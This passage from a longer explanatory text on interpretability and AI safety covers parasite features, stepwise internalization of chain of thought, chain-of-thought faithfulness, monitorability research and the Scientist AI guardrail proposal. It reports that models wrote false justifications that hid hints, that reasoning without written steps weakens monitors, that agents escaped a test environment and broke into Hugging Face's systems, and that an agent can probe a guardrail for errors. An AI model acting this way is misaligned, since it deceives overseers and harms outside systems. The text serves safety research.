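Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) that linear mappings can mislead too. They start with a language model that correctly uses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model does.

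Suppose this neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another internal value is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The singular nouns "man" and "woman" then give the pairs (−2, −1) and (2, −1). As in the earlier example, a rotation can describe each pair by its sum and difference. The sum is −3 for "man" and 1 for "woman". In a sentence about a man, replacing the sum with the one for "woman" and keeping the difference gives the pair (0, 1). The second value now means plural, so the model writes "are". The rotation has created a link between the subject's sex and the verb that the model does not have, so the experiment makes it look as if sex controls the verb.

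They call such a link a parasite feature, and found one in a case that researchers had considered plausible. When a person adds 27 and 64, the units add up to 11, so they carry a 1 to the tens. If Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, does the same, then swapping in "no carry" from another sum should change its answer from 91 to 81. They did not find such a value using rotations. They did find one using a slightly more flexible linear mapping, and the swaps made with it worked well.

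The mapping used two dimensions of the model's internal state. One separated sums with a carry from those without, and the other shifted the answer by 10. When the team removed both, the model still got 98.8 percent of sums right, compared with 99.1 percent before. Removing two random dimensions also had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to add without this supposed carry. The test is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

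Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear mapping can create such a link whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. The proof relies on amplifying the difference between inputs, and limiting the size of the mapping would restrict that amplification. But they prove a similar result, under stricter conditions, for rotations, which amplify nothing. A high score on swaps is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm, and removing the supposed value is a useful further test.

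### Testing the methods on networks with known programs

A sound method should find the steps that a network with a known program carries out, and should not find steps that it lacks.

Tracr supplies such networks, but their weights look very different from trained ones. InterpBench, a collection of transformers released in 2024, addresses this problem. Each network was trained so that interchange interventions on chosen parts have the effects expected from a known program, and so that the other parts do not affect the output. The weights are more like those of ordinary networks, and the program is still known. However, the training uses the same kind of intervention as distributed alignment search, so that method may work better on these networks than on ones trained in the usual way.

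Running a method on networks with random weights tests for false discoveries, since any algorithm it finds in them comes from chance or from the mapping. The imagined neuron with no outgoing connections is a more precise test of the same kind. The rest of the network works normally, and the method fails if it gives that neuron a role.

Transformer Programs could also serve as test cases, because they learn from examples and their code is exact. The histogram program would be a hard one. Even if a method correctly located the program's count and swapped a 7 into another input, the program would still output a label no higher than 6. Someone who looked only at the share of matching swaps would wrongly conclude that the program doesn't count to 7.

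## Language models that stop writing out their reasoning

A language model usually does better on a hard problem if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A person can read the chain of thought, but it is at best a partial explicit model, because it covers only one problem and the steps that produced the answer may have been different. Training can move such steps into the network's weights, so that the model answers immediately. This takes much less computation but leaves no written steps to check.

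*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced this idea. A model that reasons explicitly first produces steps z from the problem x, and then an answer y from both:

P(y, z | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

An implicit model sees the steps during training but goes straight from x to y when someone uses it.

### Removing the steps of a multiplication

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, point out that written steps help a model by showing it how to solve the problem during training and by serving as a scratchpad during use. Their method, stepwise internalization, keeps the training benefit and gradually removes the scratchpad.

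To multiply 12 by 34, one can add 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 to get 408. The model writes every number backwards, units first, because this makes the digits easier to predict. It first learns to write all the steps, and training then removes them from the left, one token (here a digit or a plus sign) at a time:

| Stage | Steps the model writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
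| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

The penalty at each stage is −log P(remaining steps, answer | problem). By stage 2, the text no longer contains the number 48, but the answer still depends on it, so the network has to account for it internally.

Removing tokens from the right worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the network can spread the computation for an early step over all the input positions, while a late step depends on the earlier ones and has to fit into the few positions just before the answer.

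Training is also easily disrupted, because the task changes whenever a token is removed. Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer's running statistics at each removal, and about 2 percent of the time they removed more tokens than scheduled, which gave the model some practice at the next stage. They removed eight tokens per pass through the training data, so removing the 246 tokens of intermediate steps for multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes about 31 passes. Removing 16 per pass made training fail on seven-digit numbers. Even at eight per pass, accuracy dropped and never recovered in one of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed.

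### Accuracy and speed

Deng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters:

| | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, writing all steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Correct, trained on answers alone | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Speedup from not writing steps | 6 times | 7 times | 8 times | 11 times |

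The models in the second and third rows have the same architecture and do the same task. As with the card-number checksum, the network could represent a solution, but training on answers alone didn't find it. Training can also succeed without written steps. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems, but that method is specific to arithmetic.

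GPT-2 Small could not learn to handle 11-digit numbers without writing out any steps. A version that still wrote some of the steps was right more than 70 percent of the time and ran four times as fast as one that wrote them all.

The results were weaker on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems:

| Percentage correct | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | Phi-3 3.8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
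| Writing all steps | 41 | 44 | 74 | 68 |
| Steps gradually removed | 30 | 35 | 31 | 51 |
| Trained on answers alone | 13 | 17 | 28 | 38 |

On word problems, the method recovered 17 of the 28 percentage points that written steps add for GPT-2 Small, but only 3 of 46 for Phi-3, a much larger model. The method probably does worse on word problems than on long multiplication because each word problem needs its own sequence of calculations, while long multiplication always follows the same procedure. The length of the reasoning can't explain the difference, since the steps for a typical word problem take only about 20 tokens.

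### Distilling slow reasoning

Stepwise internalization is a form of distillation, in which a fast network learns to match a slower one. The chess network that trained on Stockfish's evaluations is another example. For language models, the simplest version trains a model to give the same answer without a scratchpad as it gives with one. If it trains on answers sampled from the slow model, its target is an average over everything the slow model might have written:

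P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) P(y | x, z)

Suppose the slow model multiplies 12 by 34 correctly in 80 percent of attempts. In the other 20 percent it treats the 3 in 34 as 3 instead of 30, and gets 48 + 36 = 84. A perfectly distilled network gives 408 a probability of 0.8, so choosing its most probable answer is like taking a majority vote among many written attempts. But if the slow model makes the mistake in 80 percent of attempts, the distilled network gives 84 a probability of 0.8. Distillation measures only agreement with the slow model, so it doesn't reveal the error.

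The 2023 method also distils the slow model's internal states. A teacher network writes out its reasoning, a second network learns to predict the teacher's hidden states (the lists of numbers that pass between its layers) from the problem alone, and a student uses these predictions to answer. With GPT-2 Small, this method correctly answered 97 percent of four-digit multiplications but only 10 percent of five-digit ones. On word problems it reached 20 percent, compared with 30 percent for stepwise internalization. Deng and colleagues note that it puts all the reasoning into the states at a single position, the end of the input, whereas stepwise internalization can use every position.

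Searchformer shortens the written record without eliminating it. It first learns to imitate the full record of a search algorithm, then trains on the shorter records among those it generates.

Other systems use latent reasoning, which keeps a series of steps but represents each one as a hidden state instead of words. *SIM-CoT* (2025) distinguishes three ways to train these systems. Coconut checks only the final answer. CODI distils a written solution as a whole into the hidden steps. SIM-CoT trains each hidden step separately, which makes learning more stable.

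The choice of training target also affects how much of the hidden reasoning a researcher may be able to read. If training checks only that the answer is 408, no hidden step has to represent 48 or 360, and the network may divide the work differently. Training each hidden step to match its written counterpart gives a researcher a specific place to look for the 48, although later steps might still not use it.

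### Why this differs from compiling a complete model

A collection of written solutions shows how to solve some problems, but unlike the alarm model, it doesn't define the correct answer for every input. The network must generalize from these solutions to new problems.

Multiplication is a special case because the rules of arithmetic fully specify the right answer. There are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers, and Deng and colleagues tested the network on 1,000. At 99 percent accuracy, about ten of those answers were wrong. A calculator can immediately identify the errors, whether for these pairs or any others. For word problems, the data set includes answers to its own questions, but no program can compute the right answer to any new question, so checking an answer to a new one means solving the problem again.

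Even for multiplication, where the written steps in the training text are valid, they may be a poor description of what the network now does. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and long multiplication of two nine-digit numbers involves 81 products of single digits. The network can't compute these one after another before it gives the first digit of the answer, so it must either compute many of them in parallel or use another method.

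### Whether the written steps led to the answer

The same doubt applies to a model that still writes out its reasoning. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this by giving two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and didn't mention the hints.

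These figures may exaggerate the problem. In July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Similarly, a student who has seen the answer key may write down a calculation that leads to the answer. The calculation is part of how the student reached the answer, but the account is incomplete because it omits the answer key.

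A more direct test is to change a written step and see whether the answer changes. If someone replaces 48 with 58 in the written multiplication and the model answers 418, it is using the text. If it still answers 408, the result probably came from elsewhere, although the model might have detected the error and corrected it without writing the correction. This is the same idea as an interchange intervention, applied to words instead of internal values.

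### Hard problems without visible working

Frontier models now solve fairly hard problems without writing any steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured this with mathematics problems. Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested earlier. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model takes.

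AISI is concerned because developers commonly have one model supervise another by reading its actions and reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties this supervision relies on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

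The mathematics result shows what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, not that the text is irrelevant when the model does write. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve silently, the model probably relies partly on the written steps, and a reader has a better chance of seeing the reasoning that matters. Raising the limit from 6 minutes to 40 increases the number of problems a model can solve without writing those steps.

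Language models can develop the ability to reason without written steps even if no one removes their reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models with lower perplexity after this phase are better at it, and some changes to the architecture also help.

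Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of the same penalty used to train the alarm network. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that this logarithm is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's main test data, and below 0.8 for its recent models.

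Developers aim for lower perplexity in pretraining, so better models will tend to need written steps less. OpenAI says that a model's ability to reason without written steps is an imperfect proxy for how hard it is to monitor, but still expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

### The checks that remain

People can still check the model's answer, which is enough for some tasks. For example, a calculator can verify a multiplication however the network computed it. But many tasks have no such test, and a model can reach a correct result by harmful means that the result doesn't reveal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at detecting misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs. Supervisors lose this advantage when a model stops writing out its reasoning.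 However, a plausible written explanation can also reassure a supervisor who ought to investigate.

Another option is to ask the model for a derivation that a program can verify. After answering 408 directly, the model could write

12 × 34 = 12 × 4 + 12 × 30 = 48 + 360 = 408

and a program could confirm each equality. The derivation proves that the answer is right even if the model composed it afterwards and had found the answer in some other way. Faithfulness therefore doesn't matter for this check. Lean proofs show that it can work for arguments millions of lines long. Writing the derivation takes time again, but a user can request one only for the answers that matter.

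The evidence is strongest for problems that someone has already stated formally. As with the translated contracts, a model can still misread a word problem, for example by taking "three more than" to mean "three times". Many requests to a language model, such as requests for advice, have no formal version.

Researchers can also look for the missing steps inside the network with a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal values as input. Deng and colleagues suggest probing as a way to recover some of what their method hides. To look for the 48 in 12 × 34, researchers would record the internal values for many multiplications and train the probe to predict the first partial product. To test whether the network uses the values that encode this product, they could replace them with the corresponding values from 12 × 32, where the first partial product is 24. If the network uses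 them, its answer should change to 24 + 360 = 384.

A probe for a partial product has a known target, but a supervisor of a frontier model has to decide in advance what the probe should look for, such as signs that the model is departing from its instructions. OpenAI uses such probes as the first layer of its monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record.

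OpenAI tested this system by replaying an earlier incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and later broke into Hugging Face's systems. The alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is good evidence that the layers work in combination, at least on an incident the company already knew about. The replay doesn't show how much the probes contributed, or whether they would have been enough if the agents had written no reasoning.

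Developers can also train models to keep their written reasoning useful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's own output, which is how much the text reduces a reader's uncertainty about the model's answer. If two answers are equally likely beforehand, text that reveals which one the model will give carries one bit of information, and text that fits both equally well carries none. The method needs no labelled examples and doesn't use a monitor during training.

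They tried it on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative, and monitoring improved in all three. In models without such damage, the method helped both readers of the text and probes predict unsafe responses, and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

Written reasoning can predict a model's answer and still omit a cause of that answer. In the hint experiments, a false justification that ends by naming the chosen option carries as much information about the model's answer as a true one. Finding the hint's influence would still require running the question again without the hint.

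## Scientist AI, a safety proposal built on amortized inference

When one language model supervises another, the supervisor may share the faults it is meant to catch. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of supervisor, Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. It would look for theories that explain its data and use them to estimate probabilities, including the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

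Bengio and colleagues argue that both stages of current language model training can produce goals nobody intended. In the first stage, models learn to imitate text written by people, who sometimes deceive others and try to preserve themselves. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards the models for results that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues propose training Scientist AI only to estimate probabilities accurately, with no reward for what happens after it gives an answer.

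### Averaging over theories

The design has two parts. A world model generates causal theories in ordinary or formal language and gives each a posterior probability. An inference machine, a neural network, answers questions by averaging the predictions of these theories.

A theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. Suppose two theories of a chemical plant fit the records equally well, but the second takes three more bits. The first then has a weight of 8/9 and the second 1/9. An AI agent proposes to open a valve, which has a 0.001 chance of causing an explosion under the first theory and a 0.5 chance under the second. The averaged risk is

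8/9 × 0.001 + 1/9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.056

A system that used only the more probable theory would put the risk at 0.001.

There are far too many possible theories to average one by one, so the network amortizes the calculation. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) describes a simple way to train it. For each question, one draws a theory according to its weight and penalizes the squared difference between the network's output and that theory's answer. In the example, the target is 0.001 in eight draws out of nine and 0.5 in the ninth. The average penalty is smallest when the network outputs 0.056.

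Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although playing well takes a large network. A world model can likewise generate as many training questions as computing power allows. More computation brings the network closer to the correct average, but finding out which theory is right requires new data.

Much of the data would be text, which may be false. The system would record "someone wrote X" as an observation and treat X itself as one possible cause of that observation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Flat Earth Society page claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The system would accept that the society made the claim, but consider it very unlikely to be true because it conflicts with most other data. A user could then ask whether something is true rather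 than what a person would say about it.

### Blocking harmful actions

In the 2025 design, the world model first lists plausible interpretations of a safety rule, such as "do not endanger the public". The inference machine then estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them, and the system blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1 percent, the system would stop the agent from opening the valve.

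The 2026 version applies a similar test to the system's own answers. It compares the probability of a specified harm H if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer:

increase = logit P(H | released) − logit P(H | withheld)

Here logit p means log[p / (1 − p)]. The system withholds the answer if the increase in the logit reaches a chosen limit. Raising the risk from 0.001 to 0.002 increases the logit by 0.69, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 increases the logit by only 0.11, although it adds ten times as much probability. With a limit of 0.5, the system would withhold the first answer and release the second. The rule is therefore lenient when the background risk is already high.

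Small increases can also accumulate. If 100 answers each add 0.05, every one passes, but together they multiply the odds of harm by about 150. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say a real system would also need a limit on the whole series of answers.

### GFlowNets and trajectory balance

To average over theories, the system has to sample them in proportion to their posterior probability. A computer can score one theory by multiplying its prior by its likelihood, but it can't add up the scores of all possible theories. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Bengio's group introduced in 2021, learn to sample objects in proportion to their scores without adding up all the scores. The network builds each object in steps and estimates their sum as it trains.

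Suppose a theory of a breakdown first names a part and then a fault. There are four possible theories, with a total score of 20:

| Theory | Score | Probability of the part | Probability of the fault, given the part | Probability of the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump leaks | 3 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Pump is blocked | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Valve leaks | 10 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Valve is blocked | 6 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.30 |

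These probabilities satisfy the trajectory balance condition, which Malkin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Trajectory balance*. For every route by which the network can build an object x,

Z × P_F(route) = R(x) × P_B(route | x)

Z is the network's estimate of the total score, P_F is the probability that the network takes the route, and R(x) is the object's score. P_B is the share of that score assigned to the route. Each theory in the table has only one route, so P_B is 1. For a leaking valve, the condition gives 20 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 10. If the network could also choose the fault before the part, each theory would have two routes, and each route could receive half the score. Summing the condition over all routes to x gives Z × P(x) = R(x), so the network samples x in proportion to its score.

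Training reduces the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. If the network chose the pump and the valve equally often, with everything else unchanged, the left side for a leaking valve would be 6.25 and the right side 10. The violation would then be (log 0.625)², or 0.22, and the logarithm would be negative because the network proposes this theory too rarely. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) notes that for any fixed P_B, the only global minimum is a network that samples from the target distribution.

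Earlier GFlowNet training methods compared neighbouring steps, so a high score at the end of a long route took many updates to affect the first choice. Trajectory balance adjusts every step of the route at once. Malkin and colleagues found that this made training faster and gave better results, although long routes can make the training signal noisier.

The violation is easy to measure for any object the network visits. Suppose the network has learned Z = 4 and chooses the valve with a probability of only 0.0001. The violation is about 0.00000001 for the two pump theories and 112 for the two valve theories. A sample of 1,000 theories has a 90 percent chance of containing no valve theory, and the network then appears almost perfect while missing 80 percent of the total score. Importance weights computed from that sample would miss the problem too, because with one route per object, trajectory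 balance requires every object to have the same importance weight, Z.

GFlowNets can reduce this danger because they can also train on objects that the network didn't propose. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every existing scientific theory to score. That would correct the error in the example if anyone had ever suspected the valve, but the system could still miss a theory that nobody has thought of.

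### Sampling a language model's hidden reasoning

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, applied GFlowNets to reasoning that connects a question x to an answer y. A language model can score any reasoning z by computing P(z, y | x), the probability of z followed by the answer, given the question. A second copy of the model learns to generate z one token at a time, with probability proportional to this score. Because this copy takes the question as input, it can also generate reasoning for new questions.

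They tested the method on filling in a missing part of a story, classifying sentences as subjective or objective, and doing arithmetic with a calculator. Ordinary left-to-right writing isn't enough for the story task, because the missing sentence has to fit an ending that comes after it.

*Proof Flow* (2024), which uses GFlowNets to train a language model on formal proofs, describes a related problem. Users often want a model to favour its more probable outputs, and they usually do this by sharpening the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60 percent of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and with "B" 40 percent of the time, always followed by the same ending. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the first token raises the probability of "A" to 69 percent. Doing the same to the probabilities of complete texts lowers it to 18 percent,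 because each text that starts with "A" had a probability of only 6 percent. To get the second result, a model must take all the endings into account before choosing the first token, which a GFlowNet can learn to do during training.

Hu and colleagues take the score from a language model, so a small violation shows only agreement with that model, as in distillation. Scientist AI would need scores based on how well theories explain the data.

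### LawZero's safety argument

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop such a system. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as something researchers were building. The 2026 paper, LawZero's main technical publication on the system's safety, is theoretical and contains no experiments. It sets requirements for separating facts from claims but doesn't give an algorithm that meets them. The 2025 paper notes that amortized inference over causal theories had worked only for short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

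The 2026 paper does prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by how far they are from the correct posterior. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The proof is short, and the argument depends on whether R and C are really small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

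They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a chatbot might harm 100 users only if its guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

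But a network's errors are usually not independent. A predictor that fails to recognize one form of manipulation could approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, though, the calculation gives little idea of how small R is. The researchers suggest searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses, which could show that R is too large but not prove that it is small.

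### Objections and replies

The network may be wrong about catastrophes, the cases that matter most, because they are rare and unfamiliar. Bengio and colleagues propose estimating the network's error and leaving a margin for it. If the estimated risk is 0.6 percent but could be as high as 1.1 percent, a guardrail with a threshold of 1 percent should block the action. The network could also spend more time on difficult questions by generating explanations and checking them. Neither measure helps much if none of the network's theories includes the danger.

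An agent that searches for ways past the guardrail is more likely to exploit an error. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful actions, an agent that tries 10,000 independent variations has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues therefore say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it supervises. They would also reject requests based on contradictory or extremely improbable assumptions, for which the probability estimates are least reliable.

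Readable theories may also be too simple to predict well, but scientific theories are readable and predict a great deal when combined with simulations or other methods of inference. Applying quantum physics directly to large molecules takes too much computation, so chemists use approximate theories, and the world model could do the same. Where no compact theory works, it could include a specialized neural network as a last resort, which would preserve accuracy but leave that part of the theory unreadable. The inference machine would often be unreadable too, although users could ask it for more detailed explanations. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the network might still contain knowledge that its explanations can't express.

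Even an accurate answer can influence people. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if the system publishes a forecast of 5 percent, but a 90 percent chance if it publishes 90 percent, because customers withdraw their money. Both forecasts would be correct, so accuracy doesn't determine which to publish. The 2025 paper suggests asking for the probability given that nobody sees the answer, and having a second copy of the system judge whether publishing it would cause harm. In the 2026 version, separate code, instead of the network, chooses between self-consistent forecasts. It follows explicit rules that people can inspect, though someone still has to decide on those rules.

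Critics also argue that Scientist AI may come too late, because frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. The full design makes catching up harder because it starts from an untrained network, to avoid the human tendencies that language models learn to imitate. As a short-term measure, Bengio and colleagues propose fine-tuning existing language models as guardrails, which would be quicker but provide weaker assurance.

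### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader programme with a stricter standard of evidence. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within that model. The paper argues that above a certain level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety.

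Gross's check of the taxi networks with Storm used all three components, but the taxi's world was small and its rules were known. No comparable world model exists for an AI that acts in a city or on the internet. Scientist AI could help build one, but its network would only estimate the risk of each action, which is much weaker than a proof about everything the AI might do.

A proof inherits any loophole in its formal specification, whereas Scientist AI would consider several plausible interpretations of a rule and block an action that was too likely to violate any of them. This gives some protection against badly worded rules, but it could also block many harmless actions, and nobody has yet measured how often.
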